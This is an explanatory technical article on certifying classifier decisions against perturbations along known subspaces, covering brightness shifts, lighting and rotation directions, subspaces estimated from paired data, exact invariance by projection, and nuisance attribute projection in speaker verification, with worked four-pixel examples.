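# Certified robustness of classifiers to known perturbation subspaces

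## What it means to certify a decision along chosen directions

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a row of sensor readings, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Engineers learn how a network behaves mainly by testing it, and a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. In the early 2010s, researchers found that deliberately chosen changes to an image, too small for a person to see, could change a well-trained network's answer. The field of certified robustness developed in response. Its researchers try to prove mathematically that a classifier's decision stays the same for every change in a stated set, including changes nobody has tried.

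Certifying a classifier's decision along chosen directions means proving that changes to the input along those directions cannot alter the decision. Most work on certified robustness deals with small changes in any direction. Engineers sometimes know the likely changes in advance, however, such as a lamp dimming over a conveyor belt, a sensor drifting by a constant offset, or a camera adjusting its exposure. Although these changes can be large, they move the input along only a few directions.

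### Scores, margin and a four-pixel image

An input is a list of d numbers. For a greyscale image, these are the pixel values, with 0 for black and 1 for white. The classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second-highest, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero. A large margin alone does not prove that the decision is robust, because it does not determine how fast the scores change as the input changes.

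In a small example with d = 4, the image is x = (0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4) and the weights are w = (1, 1, −1, 0). The score is w·x = 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.2. The classifier answers A if the score is at least 0.9 and B otherwise. Treating the threshold as B's score gives a margin of 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3.

Now dim the light, so that every pixel loses the same amount. Darkening by 0.1 gives (0.7, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3) and a score of 1.1. The weights add up to 1, so each further 0.1 of darkening costs another 0.1 of score, and beyond 0.3 the answer flips to B. Yet the picture's content has not changed: every pixel is still brighter or darker than its neighbours by the same amount as before. (The arithmetic lets pixel values fall below zero, as a sensor reading taken from a reference level can.)

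### Subspaces, and how to split a perturbation

A perturbation δ is the difference between the changed input and the original, so the changed input is x + δ. In a four-pixel image, a uniform brightness shift of size t is δ = t(1, 1, 1, 1), and the set of all such shifts is a line through zero. With k independent directions, the directions form the columns of a matrix B, and the perturbation subspace V is the set of all weighted sums of those columns. Using a subspace is a strong assumption, because if V contains a change, it also contains the same change a thousand times larger and its reverse. A real lamp cannot produce all of these changes, which is one reason to want guarantees for only part of V.

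Every perturbation δ can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a part Pδ in V and a residual Qδ perpendicular to V. Here P = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ is the orthogonal projection onto V, and Q = I − P. Pδ is the point of V closest to δ. For uniform brightness, P replaces every entry of δ with the average entry, and Q subtracts that average from each entry.

Suppose we darken the four-pixel image by 0.3, but the camera cannot record values below 0. The third pixel starts at 0.2 and stops at 0, so the actual perturbation is (−0.3, −0.3, −0.2, −0.3). Its average is −0.275, which leaves a residual of (−0.025, −0.025, 0.075, −0.025). This is almost a brightness shift, but the score falls by 0.4 instead of 0.3, and the answer already flips once the darkening passes 0.25. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) includes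 this cut-off at 0 and 1 in its formula for brightness changes, but the plain subspace model omits it.

### What counts as a certificate

A certificate at an input x is a proof that the classifier makes the same decision at x + δ as at x for every δ in a stated set S. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), describes the task as finding the smallest value, over all δ in S, of the original class's score minus any other class's score. If that minimum is positive, the decision cannot change anywhere in S. The claims in the rest of this section differ mostly in the choice of S.

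Testing many values from S does not certify the decision, even when S is a short piece of a single line. Mohapatra and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who rotates an image through a million evenly spaced angles between 0° and 90°. Even if the classifier is right at both 30° and 30.00009°, it may be wrong at an angle in between. The same holds for brightness, since t can take any real value.

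A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it also certifies every true one. When a complete method refuses to certify a decision, some allowed perturbation flips it. Certification requires soundness, but completeness is hard to achieve for large networks. For networks built from ReLUs (units that pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero), complete verification against small perturbations in all directions is NP-complete, so no known algorithm has a worst-case running time that is polynomial in network size. Incomplete methods instead compute a lower bound on the minimum margin over the allowed perturbations. A negative bound is inconclusive, because either the decision is fragile or the bound is too loose.

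The scoring at VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, reflects these priorities. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

A sound proof may not hold for the deployed network very close to a boundary, because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers while the network runs in rounded floating-point arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues concede that when a counterexample is extremely close to a boundary, their rules cannot give a verdict independent of the software running the network. In the four-pixel example, a darkening of exactly 0.3 puts the score on the threshold, where a rounding error in the last digit can change the decision. A careful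 certificate would therefore cover darkening only up to slightly less than 0.3.

### Exact, bounded, or with stated confidence

The strongest claim is exact invariance, where S is all of V, so the decision must hold for shifts of any size. For a linear classifier, this requires w to be orthogonal to every direction in V. The four-pixel classifier has w·(1, 1, 1, 1) = 1, so the claim is false for it at every input. A designer can make the claim true by projecting that direction out of the input. The invariance then follows from how the classifier is built and doesn't need a new proof for each image.

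A bounded certificate covers a limited region of V, such as brightness shifts of at most 0.2 in either direction. The worst case in that range is darkening by 0.2, which leaves a score of 1.0. This is still above 0.9, which proves that the label does not change anywhere in the range. The same claim is false for shifts of up to 0.4, because t = −0.4 lowers the score to 0.8. Checking the two ends is enough here only because a linear classifier's score changes at a constant rate along the line. A network's margin can drop between the ends and recover, so checking the ends would not be enough. A bounded certificate also applies to only one input. An image with a score of 0.95 would keep its label A only down to a darkening of 0.05.

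The remaining claim comes with a stated confidence. Some methods, above all those that classify many noisy copies of the input, estimate the quantities in their proofs by random sampling, and an unlucky sample can produce a false certificate. Li and colleagues require that, if S contains a harmful perturbation, such a method has a probability of at least 1 − α, for instance 99.9%, of not certifying the decision. S can still be a range of shifts along known directions. For example, *TSS* (2020), a smoothing method for image transformations, certifies a stated range of brightness and contrast changes in this way.

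The 99.9% is the confidence level for the random sampling, not the share of shifts that are harmless. A guarantee that 99.9% of shifts are harmless would be much weaker. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) compares robustness measures and lists "no harmful perturbation exists" separately from "the share of harmful perturbations is below a tolerance". If t is drawn at random between −0.31 and 0.31, the four-pixel classifier's decision flips in only about 1.6% of cases. The classifier would therefore pass with a tolerance of 2%, although no sound method could certify that range.

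Another relaxation averages over inputs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces a noise-based certificate that needs about 2,000 runs of the network per image with a substitute whose certification step needs one. The method caps the rate at which the substitute accepts a prediction that a perturbation has flipped, at 5% in the main ImageNet experiment. This cap holds on average over future inputs and not for any particular input or class, so it does not certify an individual image, and the failures could in principle be concentrated in one rare class. That may be a sensible trade for a service that handles many inputs.

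### How this differs from a norm-ball certificate

The usual certificate takes S to be a norm ball, the set of all perturbations, in every direction, whose length is at most some radius ε. Length means Euclidean (ℓ2) length unless stated otherwise. One standard proof uses a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how much a function's output can change per unit change of its input. For a two-class problem where the sign of a single score gives the class, the certified radius is the absolute value of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant (*LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). In the four-pixel example, the score relative to the threshold is 0.3 and the constant is the length of w, √3 ≈ 1.73, so the certified radius is about 0.173.

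That radius is the largest possible, because the perturbation (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0) has this length and reaches the decision boundary. But a uniform shift by t changes all four pixels and has length 2|t|, so the ball covers brightness shifts only up to about 0.087. The decision actually stays the same under darkening up to 0.3 and under any amount of brightening.

For a linear two-class classifier, the distance to the boundary over all directions is the margin divided by the length of w. Within V, it is the margin divided by the length of Pw, because changes within V affect the score only through the part of w inside V. Here Pw = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) has length 0.5, which gives a distance of 0.6, or a shift of 0.3. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that the distance within a randomly chosen k-dimensional subspace is typically about √(d/k)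 times the distance over all directions. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries do not curve too sharply. When k is 1% of d, the factor is 10. Brightness is not a random direction, and a network may well have learned to rely on it, so the factor is only a point of reference for brightness changes.

The mismatch gets worse as images grow, because a uniform shift by t has length |t|√d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528, so √d is about 388. Hu and colleagues, who scaled norm-ball certification to networks with one to two billion parameters, highlight their ImageNet results at a radius of 1. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a ball of that radius contains uniform shifts of up to about 0.0026, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level scale. Such a shift is too small to notice, and the change in lighting when a cloud passes over the sun is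 far outside the ball.

Certifying a classifier along one direction alone is useful in practice because the certificate can cover much larger changes. Mohapatra and colleagues found that measuring a semantic change by its own parameters, such as the amount of brightening, gave certificates two to three orders of magnitude larger than converting the change into a norm ball over pixels and certifying the ball.

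A certificate on V covers nothing outside V. For example, the perturbation (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0) is nearly all residual, and a certificate for brightness changes does not cover it. A certificate on V can be combined with other guarantees. If a classifier is exactly invariant along V, any region certified by other means can be extended along V. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) proves the corresponding result for whole groups of transformations, including rotations. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) obtains a region extended in this way for a classifier that discards V. The region is a cylinder containing every perturbation whose residual Qδ has length at most R, however large the part inside V.

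### An unchanged decision can be a wrong one

None of these certificates shows that the decision is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if a model is confidently wrong at x, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong nearby. Researchers therefore usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. Computing it requires true labels, which are available for a test set but not for new images in deployment.

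A less obvious problem is that the correct label may change inside the certified region. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% when every pixel may change by up to 0.4. They altered digits within that limit so that people would read them as different digits. The model agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure, but on only 12% of those altered by hand. The certificate was still valid, because it guaranteed only that the model's prediction would stay the same, including under changes that altered the correct label.

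Restricting S to a few understood directions makes this mistake less likely, since a person can see what a brightness shift does and judge whether it should change the label. That judgement depends on the task. The flip at 0.3 in the four-pixel example is a fault if A and B stand for two kinds of machine part, but a classifier exactly invariant to brightness would be useless if they stand for "lamp on" and "lamp off".

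## How the perturbation directions come to be known

In the four-pixel example, the direction (1, 1, 1, 1) followed from the definition of a uniform brightness shift. Most real changes take more work to describe. Engineers derive the directions from the physics of a sensor or scene, differentiate a transformation such as rotation, or estimate the directions from data. The resulting subspace V may match the real change exactly, roughly, or only while the change is small, and a certificate on V protects a deployed system only to the extent that V matches the real change.

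### Sensor offsets and lighting

A constant sensor offset fits the linear model exactly. If one sensor reads too high by an unknown constant, the perturbation is a multiple of the vector with 1 in that sensor's position and 0 everywhere else. A fault in a shared power supply might shift all the readings equally, in which case the direction is again (1, …, 1).

A gain error multiplies the readings. The input x becomes (1 + g)x, so the direction of the perturbation gx depends on the input. Taking logarithms of positive readings fixes this, since the error then adds the same constant, log(1 + g), to every reading. Processing can also invalidate a model that is exact at the sensor. Cameras usually brighten dark tones when they encode an image, so a uniform offset at the sensor becomes a non-uniform change in the file. An engineer therefore has to state where in the processing chain the subspace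 V applies.

Lighting is the best-known case where physics gives an approximate subspace. If the camera records light linearly, a photograph of a scene under two lamps is the sum of the photographs under each lamp alone. But a lamp can stand in infinitely many places, so additivity alone does not keep the number of directions small. In *Lambertian Reflectance and Linear Subspaces*, Basri and Jacobs (2003) proved that for a matte, convex object, nine dimensions capture nearly all the variation that lighting causes in its images.

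Matte surfaces blur light because each point on the surface collects light from the whole hemisphere it faces, weighting each source by the cosine of its angle to the surface normal. Basri and Jacobs broke this weighting into spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent on a sphere of sine waves on a line. The single harmonic of order 0 holds 37.5% of the weighting's energy (its squared length), the three of order 1 hold 50%, and the five of order 2 hold 11.7%, for a total of 99.2%. Under any distant lighting, these nine harmonics capture at least about 98% of the energy of the reflected light.

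The result assumes that the object is convex, that its surface reflects light equally in all directions, that the light comes from far away, and that the object and camera do not move. It covers the shading on the side of an object that faces away from a lamp, but not cast shadows, such as a nose's shadow on a cheek, because a convex object cannot cast a shadow on itself. The edge of a cast shadow moves across the surface as the lamp moves, and a few fixed images cannot add up to a sharp edge in every position. Gloss causes a similar problem because a shiny surface reflects light mostly from one direction, so it blurs the lighting much less, and its highlights move with the lamp.

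Even when all the assumptions hold, capturing 98% of the energy can leave a residual too large for a certificate to cover. Energy is squared length, so the missing 2% is a residual with about 14% of the image's length. A 224 by 224 colour image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5 has length 194. If the same share carries over to its pixels, the residual can have a length of about 27, far outside a norm ball of radius 1.

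The nine basis images also depend on the object's shape and surface colour. Different faces therefore have different lighting subspaces, so a face recogniser would need a separate V for each face or a larger V that covers them all.

### Tangent directions of a transformation

Rotating an image moves it along a curved path in the d-dimensional input space. The tangent direction is the derivative of that path at zero rotation. In *Tangent Prop* (1991), Simard, Victorri, LeCun and Denker trained networks to keep their output nearly constant along such directions. Simard and colleagues later compared handwritten digits using seven tangent directions per image, including rotation, scaling and line thickness. These directions differ from image to image and describe the transformation only locally.

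A ring of eight pixels shows how quickly the path curves away. Let the brightness of pixel j, measured from mid-grey, be cos(m · 45° · j), where m is the number of bright patches around the ring. Call this pattern c, and let s be the same pattern with sine in place of cosine. Rotating the picture by θ turns c into cos(mθ)c + sin(mθ)s, so the perturbation is

δ = sin(mθ)s − (1 − cos(mθ))c.

The tangent direction is s, so V is the line through s. For m = 1 and m = 3, the vectors c and s are perpendicular and have length 2. The part of δ in V therefore has length 2 sin(mθ), and the residual has length 2(1 − cos(mθ)).

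| Rotation | One patch: part in V | One patch: residual | Three patches: part in V | Three patches: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.17 | 0.008 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| 10° | 0.35 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 30° | 1.00 | 0.27 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Doubling a small rotation angle doubles the part of the perturbation in V but quadruples the residual. The tangent is accurate over a smaller range of angles when the image has finer detail. The pattern with three patches departs from its tangent at a third of the angle at which the pattern with one patch does. Photographs have many sharp edges, so a tangent direction is accurate for them only over very small rotations.

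Adding c as a second direction would make V contain every rotation of the ring exactly. But V would then also contain −c, which turns the whole ring grey, so a classifier unaffected by any change in V could not detect the pattern. This is a good reason to certify larger rotations as a range of angles, as Mohapatra and colleagues do, rather than enlarge V until it contains the whole curve.

### Directions estimated from pairs

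Often nobody has a formula for the change, but somebody can record examples of it. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) uses "invariant pairs", two inputs that share the task-relevant content and differ in something the classifier should ignore. One of its examples is the same bird against two backgrounds. The inputs must share more than a label. Two different gulls share a label, but photographs of them also differ in the bird's shape, so a V built from such differences would contain information the classifier needs.

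The method subtracts one member of each pair from the other and applies a singular value decomposition to the differences. The decomposition finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the differences' total squared length lies along each. The first k directions become the columns of B.

Suppose a device with two sensors measures three objects on two days. The readings are (5, 3) and (3, 2) for the first object, (4, 6) and (3, 4) for the second, and (2, 2) and (3, 3) for the third. The differences are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, −1). Multiplying each difference by its transpose and adding the results gives the matrix with rows (6, 5) and (5, 6). Its eigenvalues are 11, for the direction (1, 1), and 1, for the direction (1, −1). So 11/12 of the total squared length of the differences lies along (1, 1), the direction in which both sensors shift by the same amount, which makes the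 line spanned by (1, 1) a natural choice for the perturbation subspace V.

Removing that direction does not make the two readings in each pair identical. The first object's readings, for example, become (1, −1) and (0.5, −0.5). The remaining difference could be random noise or a second kind of drift, and three pairs are too few to tell which.

Standard principal component analysis subtracts the average from the data first, but Bai and colleagues deliberately skip this step. If every pair lists the brighter image first, the average difference is the brightness shift itself, so subtracting it would remove much of the information the pairs were meant to provide.

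Pairs can also come from a single stream of data over time. In *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, Landers (2026) splits the drift into a part inside V and a residual, and suggests estimating V from differences between readings taken some time apart. Landers studied an array of gas sensors with 128 input features, recorded in ten successive batches. Training a model to be insensitive to four directions estimated before deployment worked better than using any of ten random four-dimensional subspaces. Adding a weaker penalty on all the other directions improved both the average loss and its stability over time in all ten training runs, which suggests that the four directions missed some drift that affected the loss.

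Researchers often estimate V from a network's internal features instead of its raw inputs. Some specify the directions with text or concept labels and need no pairs. The number of directions depends on the network as well as on the change. In *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, Kirti and Zylberberg (2026) applied 11 types of image corruption at five strengths to photographs of blood cells. In a conventionally trained network with 512 features, 11 directions accounted for over 90% of the squared length of the resulting feature changes. A network trained to separate class information from noise needed 33 directions to reach the same share, but it was more accurate on corrupted images (61.0% against 57.9%).

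Bai and colleagues found much larger numbers for a composite dataset of cars against different backgrounds and next to different objects. In the 512 features of CLIP, a pretrained image model, it took 151 directions to reach 90% for background changes and 166 for object changes. A change that a person can describe in one word may therefore fill a large part of the feature space.

The pairs also have to include every kind of change that matters. In each test on the car data, Bai and colleagues removed the directions estimated from 256 pairs and measured accuracy on the worst-performing group of images. Pairs that varied only the background gave 56.7%, pairs that varied only the object gave 43.8%, and an even mix gave 71.9%. Part of this gain came from tuning the models on validation data that included all the shifted groups. When the tuning favoured the training distribution instead, the mix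 reached 51.7%, only slightly above the 49.3% for background pairs alone.

### How far off the estimate can be

Principal angles measure the distance between an estimated subspace and the true one. For two subspaces of the same dimension, the largest principal angle is the largest angle between any vector in one and the closest vector in the other. Its sine is the largest fraction of a true perturbation's length that can lie outside the estimated subspace.

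Suppose the sensors in the two-sensor example drift together, so that V is the line through (1, 1). The three pairs recover this line exactly, but only because the errors in the first two happen to cancel. Without the second pair, the matrix has rows (5, 3) and (3, 2), and its leading direction is 13.3° away from the true one. The sine of 13.3° is 0.23, so every common offset has a component outside the estimated V that is 23% as long as the offset itself.

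Noise turns the estimated subspace further when the eigengap is smaller, where the eigengap is the difference between the smallest eigenvalue the method keeps and the largest it drops. If a matrix has 2 and 1 on the diagonal, an error of 0.01 in the off-diagonal entries turns the leading direction by about 0.6°. If the diagonal entries are 1.01 and 1, the same error turns it by about 32°. Close eigenvalues among the kept directions don't make the estimate of V less accurate, because V is the same subspace whichever basis is used.

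The Davis–Kahan theorem (1970) bounds how far an estimated subspace can turn from the true one. *When Can We Trust the Matching Principle?* (Rajput, 2026) restates it for an estimated matrix with error at most ε and eigengap γ. If ε is less than half of γ, the sine of the largest principal angle between the two subspaces is at most a constant times ε/γ. Bai and colleagues derive a sharper version for noise equally strong in all directions, with the angle at most half the arcsine of 2ε/γ. An error of a tenth of the gap then turns the subspace by at most 5.8°, and some examples reach this limit.

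More pairs reduce ε. Bai and colleagues assume that each observed difference is a vector in V plus independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every direction. Let n be the number of pairs and g the average squared length of the noise-free differences along the direction of V in which they vary least. With probability at least 1 − η, the sine of the largest principal angle is then at most a constant times

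(σ/√g + σ²/g) · √((d + log(1/η))/n) + (σ²/g) · (d + log(1/η))/n.

For large n the first term dominates, so halving the error takes four times as many pairs. Only the weakest direction enters the formula, so collecting many more examples of a well-covered change helps little if another change rarely appears in the pairs.

The 2026 revision of *GRIT* tests this on a task where the true subspace is known. The images are handwritten digits with two added colour cues, and the classifier must decide whether the digit is less than five. Each cue agrees with the label 95% of the time in training, and both are reversed at test time, so a classifier that relies on them fails. The two cues lie along hidden directions in the 96 features. Bai and colleagues constructed differences that change one cue at a time, added noise with σ = 0.1, and varied n from 64 to 4,096. For comparison, they trained a second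 classifier with a penalty on score differences within pairs, a method that doesn't completely remove any direction.

| Pairs | Sine of the largest angle | Angle | Accuracy, directions removed | Accuracy, penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.129 | 7.4° | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| 256 | 0.064 | 3.7° | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.9° | 80.0% | 71.4% |

From 512 pairs upwards, the error fell as n to the power −0.500 (95% interval −0.519 to −0.482), almost exactly the predicted rate. Removing the true directions gave an accuracy of 80.3%, so 4,096 pairs were nearly as good as knowing V. But with 64 pairs, the penalty worked better than completely removing directions that were 7° off.

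The weakest direction mattered at least as much as the number of pairs. When Bai and colleagues used 256 pairs and reduced g for one cue from 1 to 1/64, the sine of the largest angle rose to 0.535 and accuracy fell to 3.4%. Accuracy was 0.02% when the pairs left out that cue.

These results are a best case, because the noise was generated to match the theorem's assumptions and the method was given the dimension of V, which is two. Real pairs can have systematic errors, which do not average out as more pairs are collected. For instance, the evening photographs in every pair might also be slightly blurred.

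In an October 2026 preprint, Rajput turns the Davis–Kahan ratio into a rule for when to use the estimated directions. They are used when ε/γ is small, and otherwise sensitivity is penalised equally in all directions. For a linear model with a quadratic penalty, Rajput compares the sensitivity that remains after using the estimated directions with what remains after using the true ones. If the model's original weights lie inside V and the ratio is below 1/2, the difference is at most proportional to (ε/γ)². For other weights, it is proportional to ε/γ. Rajput's estimate of ε shrinks roughly as √(d/n), so quadrupling the data also halves the ratio. In a simulation with 32 dimensions and a gap of 0.08, following the rule mostly meant penalising all directions equally at 80 samples and using the estimated directions at 1,600.

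The results on real data are mixed. Rajput tried six sample sizes, and removing directions estimated from small rotations of clothing images improved accuracy at all of them. For features from a network that recognises human activities from motion sensors, removing the estimated directions lowered accuracy at all six. Rajput presents this as a failure to identify the directions, but also reports that the nuisance and task directions overlap in these features. If so, more samples wouldn't help, because even the true V would contain information the classifier needs. A small ε/γ therefore shows that the estimate of V is stable, but not that removing V will improve accuracy.

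The theoretical value of ε was also too pessimistic to use on real features, because the rule would always have rejected the estimated directions. Rajput replaced it with a smaller figure based partly on how much two halves of the data differ. This figure comes with no guarantee. Rajput lists a guaranteed version as an open problem, and one is needed to state a certificate for the true V rather than only for its estimate.

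### Learned perturbation sets

In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) replaced the linear description with a trained neural network. Their generator G takes an input x and a vector z, and returns a changed version of x. The perturbation set at x consists of all outputs G(x, z) where the norm of z is at most a chosen limit. The linear model is the special case G(x, z) = x + Bz, where z holds the weights of the basis directions. A neural generator can follow curved paths and change each image differently, so it can represent moving shadows and highlights.

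Wong and Kolter used a conditional variational autoencoder to train the generator on pairs of images. One part encodes each pair as a probability distribution over z, and another reconstructs the changed image from x and z. Training penalises reconstruction errors and pulls the distributions towards a standard normal distribution, which keeps z from becoming very long for real changes. They learned sets for common image corruptions and for lighting changes in indoor scenes. They then trained classifiers against these sets and certified the classifiers by adding noise to z.

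Such a certificate is a proof about the images that G can produce. For a sensor offset, V is known from how the sensor works. For a learned set, "known" means that somebody has compared the generator's outputs with real changed images and found them close enough. This knowledge is weaker and harder to inspect, since a person can look at nine basis images but can only sample from a generator. A builder could allow for the generator's errors by also certifying a small norm ball around each image it produces. The radius would have to exceed the error for every real change, but held-out pairs measure the error only for recorded changes.

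## Exact invariance by projection, and what it costs

The most thorough protection against changes in a known subspace V is to remove V from the input. If the classifier receives only Qx, where Q is a projection that maps V to zero, a shift of any size along V leaves its output unchanged. This guarantee holds for every input and requires no search or sampling. But the classifier also loses any useful information in V, and in some tasks the correct answer depends on that information.

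### An invariant classifier can use only Qx

Let f(x) be the class that a classifier assigns to x. Then f is exactly invariant along V if and only if some function g satisfies f(x) = g(Qx) for every input x.

Suppose f(x) = g(Qx). For any v in V, Qv = 0, so Q(x + v) = Qx. The function g receives the same input before and after the shift and returns the same class.

Conversely, suppose f is exactly invariant. Since x − Qx = Px lies in V, moving from x to Qx is a shift along V. Hence f(x) = f(Qx), so we can take g = f.

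The proof does not depend on how f works, so it applies to a neural network, a decision tree or a lookup table. No design can be exactly invariant and still use the part of the input inside V. The proof also applies separately to the decision and the scores. If brightening an image raises the scores of A and B by the same amount, the decision depends only on Qx, although the scores do not.

If f accepts only pixel values between 0 and 1, it cannot serve as its own g, because Qx may not be a valid image. For the four-pixel image, Qx = (0.3, 0.1, −0.3, −0.1), which has negative entries. The theorem still holds, because two valid images with the same Qx differ by a vector in V, so an invariant f gives them the same class, and g can return that class.

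Other ways of removing V work too. The differences between neighbouring pixels, (x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃, x₃ − x₄), cancel any uniform shift and keep everything else. The choice matters for perturbations outside V because Q never lengthens a residual, whereas taking differences can lengthen it by a factor of up to 1.85. A certificate for a ball around the differences may then cover only a ball with 1/1.85 times the radius around the pixels.

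The larger V is, the less information about the input the classifier receives. If V is the whole input space, Qx is always zero and f must give every input the same class. Such a classifier can still score well on a robustness measure. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, give the example of a population of 95% dogs and 5% cats, where always answering "dog" is quite robust.

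### Checking the first layer of a network

The first layer of a network computes W₁x + b₁, where W₁ is its weight matrix. Every shift in V has the form Bz, so if W₁B = 0, then W₁(x + Bz) + b₁ = W₁x + b₁. The later layers therefore receive the same input for x + Bz as for x, so the network's output is exactly invariant to shifts in V. Checking that W₁B = 0 takes one matrix multiplication and no data.

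A builder can make any network exactly invariant by replacing W₁ with W₁Q, because QB = 0. This has the same effect as projecting the input, without an extra step at run time. In floating-point arithmetic, W₁QB is usually tiny rather than exactly zero. The later layers were fitted to the old W₁, so the builder should measure accuracy again and probably retrain.

W₁ has to include everything the network does to the raw input. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, a filter whose weights add up to zero cancels a uniform brightness shift wherever it lies fully inside the image. But many such networks pad the image with zeros. At the edge, some of a filter's weights fall on the padding and the rest generally do not add up to zero, so the shift gets through. Padding with repeated edge pixels avoids this problem. A skip connection that carries the raw input past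 the first layer also lets the shift through.

Preprocessing that subtracts each image's own average brightness is exactly the projection Q for uniform brightness shifts. Subtracting the average image of the training set, which is also common, gives no invariance, because it subtracts the same vector from x and x + v, which still differ by v.

The condition W₁B = 0 is sufficient but not necessary. Take two inputs, V spanned by (1, 1), and a network with the score

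ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂).

Since ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a for every number a, the score equals x₁ − x₂, which a common shift cannot change. Yet W₁B is the column (1, −1, 1, −1) rather than zero. For the input (5, 3), the four hidden units have the values 5, 0, 3 and 0. Lowering both inputs by 4 changes those values to 1, 0, 0 and 1, but the later layer cancels the change, so the score is 2 both times.

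A network that fails the check may therefore still be invariant. A single input where f(x) and f(Qx) differ proves that it is not, since by the theorem an invariant classifier has f(x) = f(Qx) for every x. If the two agree on every input tested, they may still differ on others.

### The four-pixel classifier after projection

The four-pixel classifier had weights w = (1, 1, −1, 0) and answered A if the score was at least 0.9. Projection subtracts the average weight, 0.25, from each weight, so Qw = (0.75, 0.75, −1.25, −0.25). These weights sum to zero, so a uniform change in brightness no longer affects the score. For x = (0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4), the new score is 0.6 + 0.45 − 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.7.

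With the old threshold, this image would now get the answer B. The old score was the new one plus the image's average brightness, which is 0.5 here, so the threshold should fall to 0.4. The margin is then 0.3 again, and the new classifier agrees with the old one on every image with an average brightness of 0.5, but disagrees on some others. For example, a blank image with every pixel at 0.95 had an old score of 0.95 and got the answer A. Every blank image now scores 0, so no threshold can separate bright blanks from dark ones.

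Changes outside V can still flip the decision. The shortest change that reaches the boundary is about (−0.082, −0.082, 0.136, 0.027). It points along −Qw and has length 0.3/1.658 = 0.181, where 1.658 is the length of Qw. This is slightly longer than the 0.173 needed before projection, because the margin is the same and Qw is shorter than w.

The certified region is now a cylinder containing every δ whose residual Qδ is shorter than 0.181. It includes the darkening by 0.3 in which one pixel stopped at 0, because the residual there has length 0.087. That darkening changed the original classifier's prediction. Pfrommer and colleagues obtain such cylinders for networks by projecting and then adding noise.

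This gain in radius depends on measuring perturbations by their Euclidean length. If an attacker can instead change each pixel by up to ε, a linear classifier's score can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. In the example, that sum is 3 both before and after projection. But projection turns the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), which raises the sum from 1 to 1.5. In a large image, subtracting the average can nearly double the sum. A classifier that relied on a single pixel then also relies on the average, and the attacker can change its score through both.

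*On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Langenberg, Balda and colleagues, 2019) gives a condition that rules this out for linear classifiers on data with no component in V. Replacing w with Qw leaves their accuracy unchanged, and it does not weaken them against per-pixel changes as long as the ratio of the sum of the weights' absolute values to their Euclidean length does not rise. The condition is stricter than necessary. In the four-pixel example, the ratio rises from 1.73 to 1.81, but the classifier is no weaker because the sum stays at 3.

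### Removing the telephone from a voice

Speaker verification was an early use of exact projection. The task is to decide whether two recordings come from the same person, but a change of handset or telephone line can make recordings of one person sound like different people. Alex Solomonoff, William Campbell and their colleagues developed nuisance attribute projection in the mid-2000s to remove such differences. *SVM Based Speaker Verification using a GMM Supervector Kernel and NAP Variability* (Campbell, Sturim and colleagues, 2006) combined it with support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin.

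The projection acts on a summary of each recording, called a supervector. The system starts from a general model of speech made of several hundred clusters of sound features. It moves the cluster centres to fit the recording and joins them into one long vector. Campbell, Karam and Sturim, in *Speaker Comparison with Inner Product Discriminant Functions*, used 512 clusters with 60 features each, so their supervectors had 30,720 entries. They removed a subspace of 100 dimensions, about 0.3% of the total.

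In *The Likelihood Ratio Decision Criterion for Nuisance Attribute Projection in GMM Speaker*, Vesnicer and Mihelič (2008) describe how to estimate V from speakers who each made several recordings. They subtract each speaker's average supervector from the supervector of each of that speaker's recordings. The remainders should mostly reflect the effect of the telephone, and their leading principal components become the columns of B.

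One reason to expect the telephone's effect to be additive is that a telephone line filters the sound, and the usual speech features are computed from the logarithm of the sound's spectrum, which turns filtering into addition. But the supervector is derived from those features by a further step, and Vesnicer and Mihelič note that nobody had yet presented explicit evidence that it splits into a speaker part plus a telephone part. The invariance is therefore exact only for shifts of the supervector along V, and it protects against a new telephone only to the extent that the telephone causes such a shift.

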